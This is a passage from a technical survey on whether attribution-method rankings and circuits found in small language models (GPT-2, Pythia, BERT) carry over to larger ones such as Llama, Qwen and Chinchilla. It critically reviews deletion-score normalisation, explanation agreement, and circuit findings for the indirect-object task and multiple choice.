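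The trend is also not general. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) cites earlier work on RoBERTa-large, a model of similar size (355M parameters), whose results depended strongly on the dataset and the attribution method.

### Why raw deletion scores cannot be compared between models

A more basic problem with the DeBERTaV3 trend is that each model has its own highest and lowest possible deletion score. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models, each with four inputs that are all 1:

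f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and the correct importance of each input is its weight. Deleting the inputs of f₁ from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the one for f₂ gets a better score because f₂ relies mostly on one input.

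Interactions between words also change the limits on the score. If either of two words is enough for the model's prediction, deleting the first changes nothing, so even the best possible order gets a low score. If the prediction requires both, deleting either one has the full effect.

The limits vary a great deal in real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An explanation that scores 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score:

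normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

If the lowest possible score were 0 for both models, 0.25 would become 0.83 for the first and 0.31 for the second.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every deletion order, and 12 words can be deleted in 479 million orders. For longer texts, a beam search builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. A search that kept five orders took about a minute for a 100-word text on BERT. Models trained on AG-News, a collection of news stories, needed 1,000 kept orders for stable results.

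Edin and colleagues applied this to 12 language models. They measured how far normalising changed each ranking with the Kendall correlation, the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. The columns show whether the test deletes the highest- or lowest-scoring words first:

| Dataset | Models, highest first | Methods, highest first | Models, lowest first | Methods, lowest first |
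|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalising changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The value of 0.25 on AG-News means that more than a third of model pairs switched places.

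Heyen and colleagues compared raw scores between models, so their result does not establish that LIME is more faithful on larger ones. The largest DeBERTaV3 might start out more confident, which leaves more probability to lose, or it might rely on fewer words. Nobody has normalised those scores. The problem is much smaller when testing whether rankings of methods transfer, because each ranking compares methods on a single model.

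### Whether sibling models rely on the same words

One can check whether a small model and a large one receive the same explanation, instead of scoring the explanations. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, made this comparison for Llama-2 models with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. The developer of Llama-2 trained the three sizes independently on the same two trillion tokens. Rai and colleagues fine-tuned them for natural language inference and for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They did the same with BERT-base (110M) and four smaller relatives.

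For each text, they took each model's three highest-scoring words and divided the number of words two models shared by the number of distinct words across both sets. One shared word gives 0.2, two give 0.5 and three give 1. If each model's three words were chosen at random from 25, the average would be about 0.08.

| Pair | Inference, LIME | Inference, SHAP | Questions, LIME | Questions, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
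| Llama-2 70B and 13B | 0.205 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 70B and 7B | 0.193 | 0.344 | 0.177 | 0.261 |
| Llama-2 13B and 7B | 0.180 | 0.358 | 0.172 | 0.317 |
| BERT-base and DistilBERT | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| BERT-base and BERT-Medium | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| BERT-base and BERT-Mini | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| BERT-base and BERT-Tiny | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Rai and colleagues conclude that small and large models from the same family rely on different words. When LIME is used to rank words by importance, two Llama-2 models typically share about one of their top three. Most of this mismatch cannot be due to the models giving different answers. The 70B model is right on 91.1% of the inference examples and the 7B model on 85.5%, so they must give the same correct answer on at least 76% of them.

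Differences between models' answers can still contribute to differences between their explanations. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined three models from one family, with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, on questions the smallest got wrong. When a larger model corrected the mistake, every part of the prompt counted against the wrong token. When the mistake remained, the importance scores had nearly the same distribution at all three sizes.

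LIME and SHAP give different estimates of how similar the sibling models are. SHAP gives higher agreement than LIME for every Llama-2 pair, while LIME gives higher agreement in seven of the eight BERT comparisons, all except BERT-Tiny on inference. Agreement between the 70B and 13B Llama-2 models on inference is 0.205 with LIME and 0.574 with SHAP, so at least one method is a poor measure of how much the models rely on the same words.

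All of these numbers measure agreement between models, not faithfulness. If two models use different words, their explanations will differ even when both are faithful, and a shared bias, such as a preference for the first word, can make unfaithful explanations agree. LIME's random sampling can also lower agreement. Rai and colleagues averaged three runs and found that the average barely varied, but they don't report comparing two LIME runs on the same model, or two fine-tuned copies of the same size. Without these comparisons, their results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from size.

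### Controlling how many words are kept

Tests on large generative models need some changes, because these models produce a new token at each step and often handle text with missing words poorly. One approach removes words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so a word with a score of 0.9 stays in the text 90% of the time. The test then measures how much the model's next-token predictions change.

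Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favours methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. With Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, DeepLIFT kept 20, and Value Zeroing, which zeroes each token's representation in turn, kept 8. In the version of the test that keeps important words, random scores beat six of the seven real methods.

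To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, if two words have scores of 0.25 and 0.81, the average is 0.53. With α = ½, the scores become 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.70, and their order stays the same. They repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the resulting curve.

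The version that removes important words gives these averages over five datasets, with ranks among the seven methods in brackets. Higher is better:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 (1) | 0.420 (1) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 (2) | 0.370 (6) |
| Gradient | 0.878 (3) | 0.385 (3) |
| Input×Gradient | 0.878 (4) | 0.372 (5) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 (5) | 0.366 (7) |
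| Attention | 0.768 (6) | 0.416 (2) |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 (7) | 0.378 (4) |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.377 |

The same method ranks first on both the 8B and 70B models, but DeepLIFT and attention swap places, and the rank correlation is below 0.2. The second-best method on the 8B model does slightly worse than random scores on the 70B model.

Grad-ELLM's consistent wins are weaker evidence than they seem. Huang and Chan developed the method, which combines gradients with attention, and chose the number of layers it uses for each model and dataset based on its results on this same test. The other methods mostly ran with default settings. On the 70B model, Grad-ELLM leads attention by only 0.004.

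Something other than size may have changed the rest of the order. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are almost the same size, yet their rankings correlate at only about 0.3. The 70B model also ran with its parameters rounded to four bits. On the 8B model, scores are much higher for BoolQ than for the other datasets, so BoolQ dominates that model's average. Within individual datasets, the correlation between the 8B and 70B rankings ranges from −0.13 on short film-review sentences to 0.86 on full film reviews.

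### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty test each explanation against chance. Their method, ICE, keeps the 20% of words that the explanation scores highest, removes the rest and measures how much of the model's original prediction remains. It repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance level.

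In their example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. If 46 of the 50 random selections preserve less, the win rate is 92%.

They compared attention and the gradient on seven models. Each cell gives the win rate for attention, then for the gradient, in per cent:

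| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
| Mistral (7B) | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
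| DeepSeek (7B) | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |

Attention did better than the gradient in 11 of 12 comparisons on the models up to 3B and in 14 of 16 on the larger ones, so this ranking transfers well across these sizes. It does not hold for BERT-base, where the gradient did better on three of five datasets, but BERT also differs from the other models in architecture and training.

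The better method does not always work well. Of the 56 win rates in the table, 18 are below 50%, meaning the explanation did worse than random words. On Llama 3.1, the gradient sometimes gave its highest score to the word "a" and ignored the adjectives. The win rates do not rise or fall steadily with model size, and the 3B Llama does better than the 8B Llama in most cells.

Raw scores can hide such failures in larger models too. Basu and Chakraborty also applied the comparison to sentences in step-by-step reasoning. On one sentiment dataset, a 70B Llama had a high raw deletion score of 0.86 because removing almost any sentences changed the output, but the sentences chosen as important beat only 20% of random selections.

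Whether results appear to transfer between model sizes also depends on what replaces the removed words. With plain deletion, attention's win rates on e-SNLI are almost equal for the two Llama models, at 86.4% for 3B and 85.2% for 8B. When Basu and Chakraborty filled the gaps with words from other examples, the rates became 42.6% and 74.0%. On the 3B model, the change also puts the gradient far ahead of attention, at 83.4%.

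Training can cause such differences without any change in size. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of the 2B-parameter Gemma model, one fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow instructions. After they erased the words that KernelSHAP scored highest, 0.6% of the texts fell outside the normal range for the fine-tuned version, compared with 81.4% for the instruction-trained version.

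They therefore used a second language model to rewrite the important words fluently, and measured how many words it had to replace before Gemma changed its answer. For the fine-tuned version, it had to replace about 34% of the words in short film reviews when a simple gradient method chose them, and 44% when KernelSHAP did, which was no better than choosing words at random. Simple methods were generally less effective on the instruction-following version. Someone comparing a small fine-tuned classifier with a large chat model could easily mistake this effect of training for an effect of size.

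### An improvement that held from 3B to 8B

One ranking did hold in every comparison. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) covers how to explain long answers, in which later sentences depend on earlier ones. The usual approach scores only the prompt's direct influence on the sentence being explained. The paper's method, CAGE, also follows influence through the sentences the model has already written.

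Suppose the last sentence of an answer depends 30% on prompt sentence A and 70% on an earlier sentence of the answer, which itself depends 20% on A and 80% on prompt sentence B. The usual approach gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0. CAGE gives A 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 and B 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a matrix M holds the direct influences, with negative values removed and each row scaled to add up to 1, the total influences are M(I − M)⁻¹.

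CAGE needs another attribution method to supply the direct influences, and Walker and Ewetz tried five. They tested each with and without CAGE on Llama 3 (3B) and Qwen 3 (4B), using two datasets and two versions of the deletion test. Adding CAGE improved the results in all 40 comparisons, and in the same 40 comparisons on the 8B versions of both families. The average improvement was 11% for both the smaller models and the 8B models. CAGE also improved the results in all four comparisons of a smaller test on Qwen 3 (14B).

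Some of the wins are tiny, such as 0.168 against 0.169, and the comparisons share examples, so they are not 40 independent results. This ranking is also easier to preserve than a ranking of unrelated methods, because both sides of each comparison use the same direct influences and are affected by any weakness of the underlying method on a particular model. Still, the improvement does not depend on one method, model family or dataset.

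The results were less uniform on a different measure. In maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, Walker and Ewetz counted how many of the relevant sentences received a fair share of the total score. CAGE did better in all ten comparisons on the smaller models but in only seven of ten on the 8B models. It did slightly worse in the other three.

On the same maths measure without CAGE, the five underlying methods ranked in the same order at 4B and 8B in Qwen 3, but their order changed between the 3B and 8B Llama models. Integrated Gradients fell from first on the 3B Llama (0.551) to fourth on the 8B version (0.160), and the rank correlation between the two Llama sizes is −0.5.

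## Whether circuits found in small language models recur in large ones

A word-importance score shows which parts of a text affected a model's answer, but not how the model used them. Circuit researchers look for the internal parts that carry out a task, mainly attention heads and MLPs (the parts of each layer that process each token separately). The work is slow, and the most detailed circuits come from small models. If the same circuits recur in larger models, researchers can build on that work instead of starting again with each model.

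### Activation patching

Take the sentence "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Activation patching shows which parts of a model help it choose between the two names:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John". The usual measure is the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores (logits) that the model gives the two names before it turns them into probabilities.
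2. Run the model on an altered sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the mango, and store its activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with the stored output. Everything later in the model recomputes as usual.
4. Record the change in the logit difference.

If patching one head lowers the logit difference from 3 on the original sentence to 1, that head carries information about who gives and who receives. If patching doesn't change the difference, the head may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may have compensated.

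The change is the head's total effect, including its influence through all later parts of the model. Path patching isolates one connection by changing only what one part receives from another, so it can show which heads pass information to which others.

### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to trace this task backwards from the output of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit they found has 26 heads and works in three steps:

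1. **Detect the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads locate it by another route.
2. **Steer away from it.** S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass on where the repeated name stood and, to a lesser extent, which name it was.
3. **Copy the other name.** Name-mover heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the output. Because of the second step, they attend mostly to "Mary".

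More generally, when a text contains A followed by B and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it. This requires an earlier previous-token head to record at B that A came just before. In the name task, the induction heads supply a position instead of a prediction.

There are also negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name, and backup name movers, which take over when the ordinary ones are missing. Removing all the ordinary name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so a small effect from an ablation is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the removed part.

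Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is who. The circuit alone retained 87% of the logit difference. It failed a stricter test, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. For some sets of heads, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

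The size of the circuit also depends on how it is defined. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads that passes a threshold of 0.9 on its own measure. It finds three heads in GPT-2 Small and two in each of five Stanford models of the same size. The Stanford models differ only in their random seed, but their training and attention scaling differ from GPT-2 Small's. A difference of one head between a small model and a large one would therefore be weak evidence that size affects the circuit.

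Wang and colleagues also took a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again affected the output directly, but some did not attend to the two names, so their behaviour seemed more complex than that of the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

### Five ways for circuits to match

Whether GPT-2 Medium has "the same circuit" depends on what has to match. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence, which apply to name-mover heads as follows:

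| Axis | What matches between the models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have heads that copy the right name to the output |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Relational | The heads take direction from S-inhibition heads in both models |
| Configurational | The heads occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

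Trott considers only the functional match necessary. Matches on the other axes strengthen the case and make the claim more specific. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 6 in one model to correspond to head 6 in another.

Trott cites evidence that induction heads recur in models of various sizes, appear at similar points in training, sit at similar relative depths and depend on previous-token heads. Induction heads also help predict text in general, so training should favor them in any language model. Researchers have studied name movers mostly on sentences about two people, so there is less reason to expect them in every model.

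### The same algorithm in Pythia from 160M to 2.8B

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models. They searched for circuits in models from 70M to 2.8B parameters and tracked task performance up to 12B. Besides the name task, they used three others:

- **Greater-than**: complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
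- **Gendered pronouns**: choose "he" or "she" to match a name.
- **Subject-verb agreement**: continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is".

By the end of training, all but the weakest model performed about equally well on each task, so differences in ability can't explain much of the difference between the models' circuits.

The components appeared at similar times in training across model sizes. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. On the name task, models from 410M to 2.8B parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model.

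To test whether the algorithm was the same, Tigges and colleagues measured three connections in models from 160M to 2.8B:

- from name movers and copy-suppression heads to the output
- from S-inhibition heads to the name movers
- from induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads

Copy-suppression heads lower the score of names that have already appeared. For each connection, the measure is

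share = (effect of the heads of the expected type) / (effect of all heads that could influence that step).

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write directly to the output. After the circuit formed, the shares stayed fairly level for the rest of training.

This is good evidence of functional, developmental and relational matches within the family. The relational match is the least convincing, because a head only had to score above average on the relevant test to count as an induction or duplicate-token head, which makes a high share easier to reach. The circuits also differ in places. The larger models use duplicate-token heads, but the 160M model does not. Copy suppression works against the correct name in GPT-2 Small, while in Pythia it helps by lowering the score of the wrong name.

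The heads that make up a circuit can change during training, even within one model. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", weakened late in training as a head in another layer took over. Performance held steady through such changes. In larger models, the circuit's components tended to change less from one checkpoint to the next.

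Larger models also had larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, using gradient estimates to rank the connections. The correlation between model size and the number of parts in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both the name task and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes from 70M to 2.8B, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is significant. Larger models also have more heads, so a circuit can gain parts without taking up a larger share of the model.

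Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more than one algorithm, and that their results may be specific to Pythia.

### Different circuits at the same size

Other model families suggest that the caution about Pythia is justified. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared the name task in three models that each use about 1B parameters per token. OLMoE has 7B in total but activates only some of them at a time. Xu picked out heads by where they attend, replaced each group's output with its average and recorded how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. The last three columns give the change in percentage points:

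| Model | Correct before | Previous-token heads removed | S-inhibition heads removed | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | +1 | −18 |

A different type of head matters most in each model. Size cannot explain this, and training data probably doesn't fully explain it, because OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar data. The comparison includes only one copy of each model, so the random seed might also explain part of the difference.

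The Pythia row seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers contribute strongly in this family. Much of the conflict may come from how the studies identified name movers. Xu used attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues also required that the heads copy names and that ablating them reduce performance. Backup heads could also hide the effect of removing one group. When Xu removed the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy in Pythia fell by 53 points and the wrong name became more likely than the correct one.

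Xu's numbers also need some caution because GPT-2 Small prefers the right name only 57% of the time in this study, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3% on very similar sentences. Xu's paper concludes that GPT-2 Small cannot do the task and does not explain the discrepancy.

The layers that do a given job can also differ between models of similar size. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that heads used for many tasks are concentrated in the first three layers of GPT-2 Small, while later layers seem to do this work in Pythia-160M.

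Even within a single large model, the circuit can depend on the wording of the sentences used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A circuit derived from sentences that mention the recipient first scored 0.87 on such sentences but only 0.54 when the giver came first. A circuit derived from the reverse order scored 0.94 and 0.93 on the two orders. If a small model's circuit came from one order and a large model's from the other, a difference caused by wording might be mistaken for an effect of size.

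Models with different attention heads may still share structure at a more abstract level. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for a small number of directions in a model's activations that are sufficient for a task (keeping only them preserves performance) and necessary (removing them reduces performance to near chance). The six models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 32B and came from four families. In all six, a single direction controlled subject-verb agreement, and flipping it made the models choose the wrong verb form. For the name task, each model used small sets of directions at two places. A linear map connected the two places and transferred between families.

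In an experiment with toy models, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on the same task with different random seeds. The important directions in any two of them were almost at right angles, with an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04. After a linear change of coordinates, the information in them correlated at about 0.99. On Trott's configurational axis, these models match almost perfectly if a linear change of coordinates is allowed, but not if the directions must be the same.

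This supports the idea that large and small models share some structure, which is a weaker claim than that they share a circuit. Two models that solve the same task must both represent the answer somewhere, so we should expect some alignment between them. The transferable map between two stages is more informative because it concerns how the models get from one step to the next. It still doesn't identify the heads responsible, which someone would need to know to reuse the GPT-2 Small circuit elsewhere.

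### Pythia, Qwen2.5 and grouped-query attention

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that attention design affects circuits more than model size does. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to better matches. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but four sets of keys and values, so seven query heads share each set.

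Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage. The tests were the name task, an induction task with repeated random tokens, and recall of simple facts such as the capital of France. Fact recall has two counts, one using the facts that the model being tested knows and one using only the facts that all three models in the family know.

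| Model | Names | Induction | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Results appear to differ much more between model families than between model sizes. Induction takes 28 ablations in Pythia-6.9B but only six in Qwen2.5-7B. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, which would help interpretability because many large models use this design.

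The ablation counts do not measure the same thing in the Pythia and Qwen families. According to the paper's appendix, ablating a set of keys and values disables every query head that shares it. The five top-scoring heads for the name task in each Qwen model all belong to one such group. If the induction test worked the same way, the six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B disabled 7 to 42 query heads, depending on how many groups they covered. That range includes the 28 heads ablated in Pythia-6.9B, so the two circuits might be about equally concentrated.

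Some of the Pythia counts are also hard to interpret. Pythia-160M needs 135 ablations and has only 144 heads, so the test did not isolate a circuit. It also has no measurable induction ability. Pythia-6.9B needs 93 ablations on shared facts but four on its own facts, so its gap with Qwen2.5-7B depends mostly on the choice of facts. Venkatesh attributes this to the shared facts being easier.

Even if the difference in concentration is real, grouped-query attention may not be the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts for facts differed too, since Pythia was given unfinished sentences and Qwen was given questions. Isolating the effect would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

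Within each family, the counts show no single trend with model size. The induction counts rise from 22 to 28 in Pythia and from 2 to 6 in Qwen, while the counts for names in Pythia go from 5 to 2 to 3. This does not necessarily conflict with Tigges and colleagues' report that circuits grow, because they counted the parts that are enough to do a task, while Venkatesh counted the parts that must be removed to stop the model from doing it. A model with many backup heads could have a small circuit by the first measure and a large one by the second.

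Venkatesh also reports that the most important heads for facts in Qwen2.5 shift abruptly from layer 4 in the 0.5B model to the first layer in the 1.5B and 7B models. The paper is inconsistent about how many ablations the smallest model needs. The number is one in the table and in one passage, but eight in another passage, where it is the basis for the claim that the circuit collapses to a single bottleneck in the larger models. If the correct number is one, the count does not change with model size.

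The change in location has better support. Ablating all heads in the first layer reduced accuracy on facts by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. But drops this large may mean that the ablation broke the whole model, not just a circuit for recalling facts, because every later layer builds on the first layer's output.

Several results suggest this. In the 1.5B model, the same first-layer head ranks highest for both names and facts, although the tasks have little in common. In the 7B model, the top heads for the two tasks share one set of keys and values. Xu found that random heads in an early layer can also matter a great deal. In OLMo 1B, removing five selected heads, mostly in the first layer, reduced accuracy at continuing sequences by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layers reduced it by 57.5 points on average.

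Venkatesh compared the top heads only with heads in other layers, whose removal did no harm. This shows that the first layer is special, but not that its role is specific to the task. A better control would ablate other heads in the first layer and measure how well the damaged model predicts ordinary text. If the model still predicts ordinary text well but no longer recalls facts, the ablation removed something specific to recall. The paper reports no such test, so it remains unproven that one head carries the circuit in the two larger Qwen models.

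On Trott's axes, these counts are also weak evidence of whether a circuit recurs. Venkatesh did not test whether the top heads for the name task are name movers, S-inhibition heads or something else, so there is no evidence of a functional match. On position, the top Pythia head's relative depth falls from about two thirds to one half and then stays there as model size increases (layer 8 of 12, 12 of 24 and 16 of 32), although Venkatesh describes the head as moving deeper. In Qwen, the top head is in the last layer of the 0.5B model but the first layer of the two larger models, a clear positional mismatch within one family.

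### Multiple choice in a 70B model

Small models can't do some tasks, so they have no circuit for those tasks to compare with a large model's. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the 70B Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla scored 68% on a broad test of knowledge, while the 1B and 7B models of the same family scored 25% and 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing. The smaller models also failed when the question only asked which option matched a given word, so lack of knowledge wasn't their only problem.

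The study by Lieberum and colleagues therefore tests whether the methods transfer to a large model, not whether a circuit does. It leaves open whether other models use a similar algorithm. Models much smaller than Chinchilla, including the 8B Llama that Mueller and colleagues tested, can now answer simple multiple-choice questions, so a comparison across sizes is possible.

They began with logit attribution. A transformer adds the outputs of all its heads and MLPs together, rescales the sum and converts it into logits. If the scale is held fixed, each part makes a separate contribution. For a part with output f, its direct effect on the correct letter is

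effect = (1/r) · [ u_correct · f − average of u_letter · f over A, B, C and D ],

where r is the scale and u is the direction that the model uses to score a letter. A single run gives the effect of every part, which makes the method cheap even at 70B.

Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Lieberum and colleagues then checked these 45 parts by activation patching, running the model on one question while inserting the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different answer. This recovered most of the model's performance on the second question, so the 45 parts carry the answer to the output.

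When Lieberum and colleagues patched single parts of the model, the two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and they could not fully explain why. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect because it passes information about the correct answer's text to other important heads.

Attention patterns helped sort the 32 heads into rough groups. The "correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. Some other heads attend to all the letters about equally, and some always attend to the same letter. Another group seems to amplify information that is already there. The tools that had worked on small models thus also worked for finding and sorting the last parts of the circuit in a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 Small, though much of the earlier part remained unmapped.

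Explaining what the correct-letter heads represent was harder. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the queries and keys encode a position in a list, such as "the third option". They reduced the queries and keys to three dimensions and found that the heads worked as well as before on ordinary questions. If the three dimensions stand for list position, they should also work when the questions look different. They tested this by changing the prompts and patching in the attention from the reduced queries and keys:

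- Using different punctuation between the options, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- Replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, reduced the benefit of the patch to between a third and a half of the loss (how improbable the model finds the right answer).
- Replacing the letters with numbers told them little, because Chinchilla itself did badly on those questions.

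The results with random letters show that "position in a list" is only part of the explanation, because otherwise the names of the options would not matter. Some of what the heads use is tied to the letters A to D, perhaps because lists with those labels are common in the training data. The three-dimensional account fits ordinary exam questions almost perfectly, so a test on those questions alone would have missed the error.

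## Rankings of circuit-finding methods, from known circuits to Llama

Wang and colleagues traced the name-task circuit in GPT-2 Small largely by hand. Automated methods score every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones, but different methods keep different connections. Nobody knows the true circuit in a model like Llama, so researchers also test the methods on small networks whose circuit they built themselves. Those tests help in choosing a method for Llama only if the ranking of methods on the small networks also holds on Llama.

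### Networks with an answer key

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer. One of their programs computes, at every position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". The compiler works in six steps:

1. Turn the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each operation can output.
3. Translate each operation separately. A calculation on single tokens becomes an MLP, and an operation that moves information between tokens becomes an attention head.
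4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the model's activations for each variable.
6. Write out the weights.

In the example, an MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Those two parts are the circuit, so a method that picks out anything else is wrong.

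Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but it represented the target positions differently from the original program, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. They advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

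Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new networks to follow a known circuit. They assigned each part of the circuit to a part of the new network and left some parts unassigned. Training then combined three goals:

- The network gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- When an assigned part receives its activation from a second input, the output changes exactly as it would in the original circuit.
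- When an unassigned part receives its activation from a second input, the output doesn't change.

The third goal is an addition to an earlier training method. Without it, unassigned parts did some of the computation, which made the answer key wrong. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network. The collection has 86 networks, including one that follows a simplified version of the name-task circuit.

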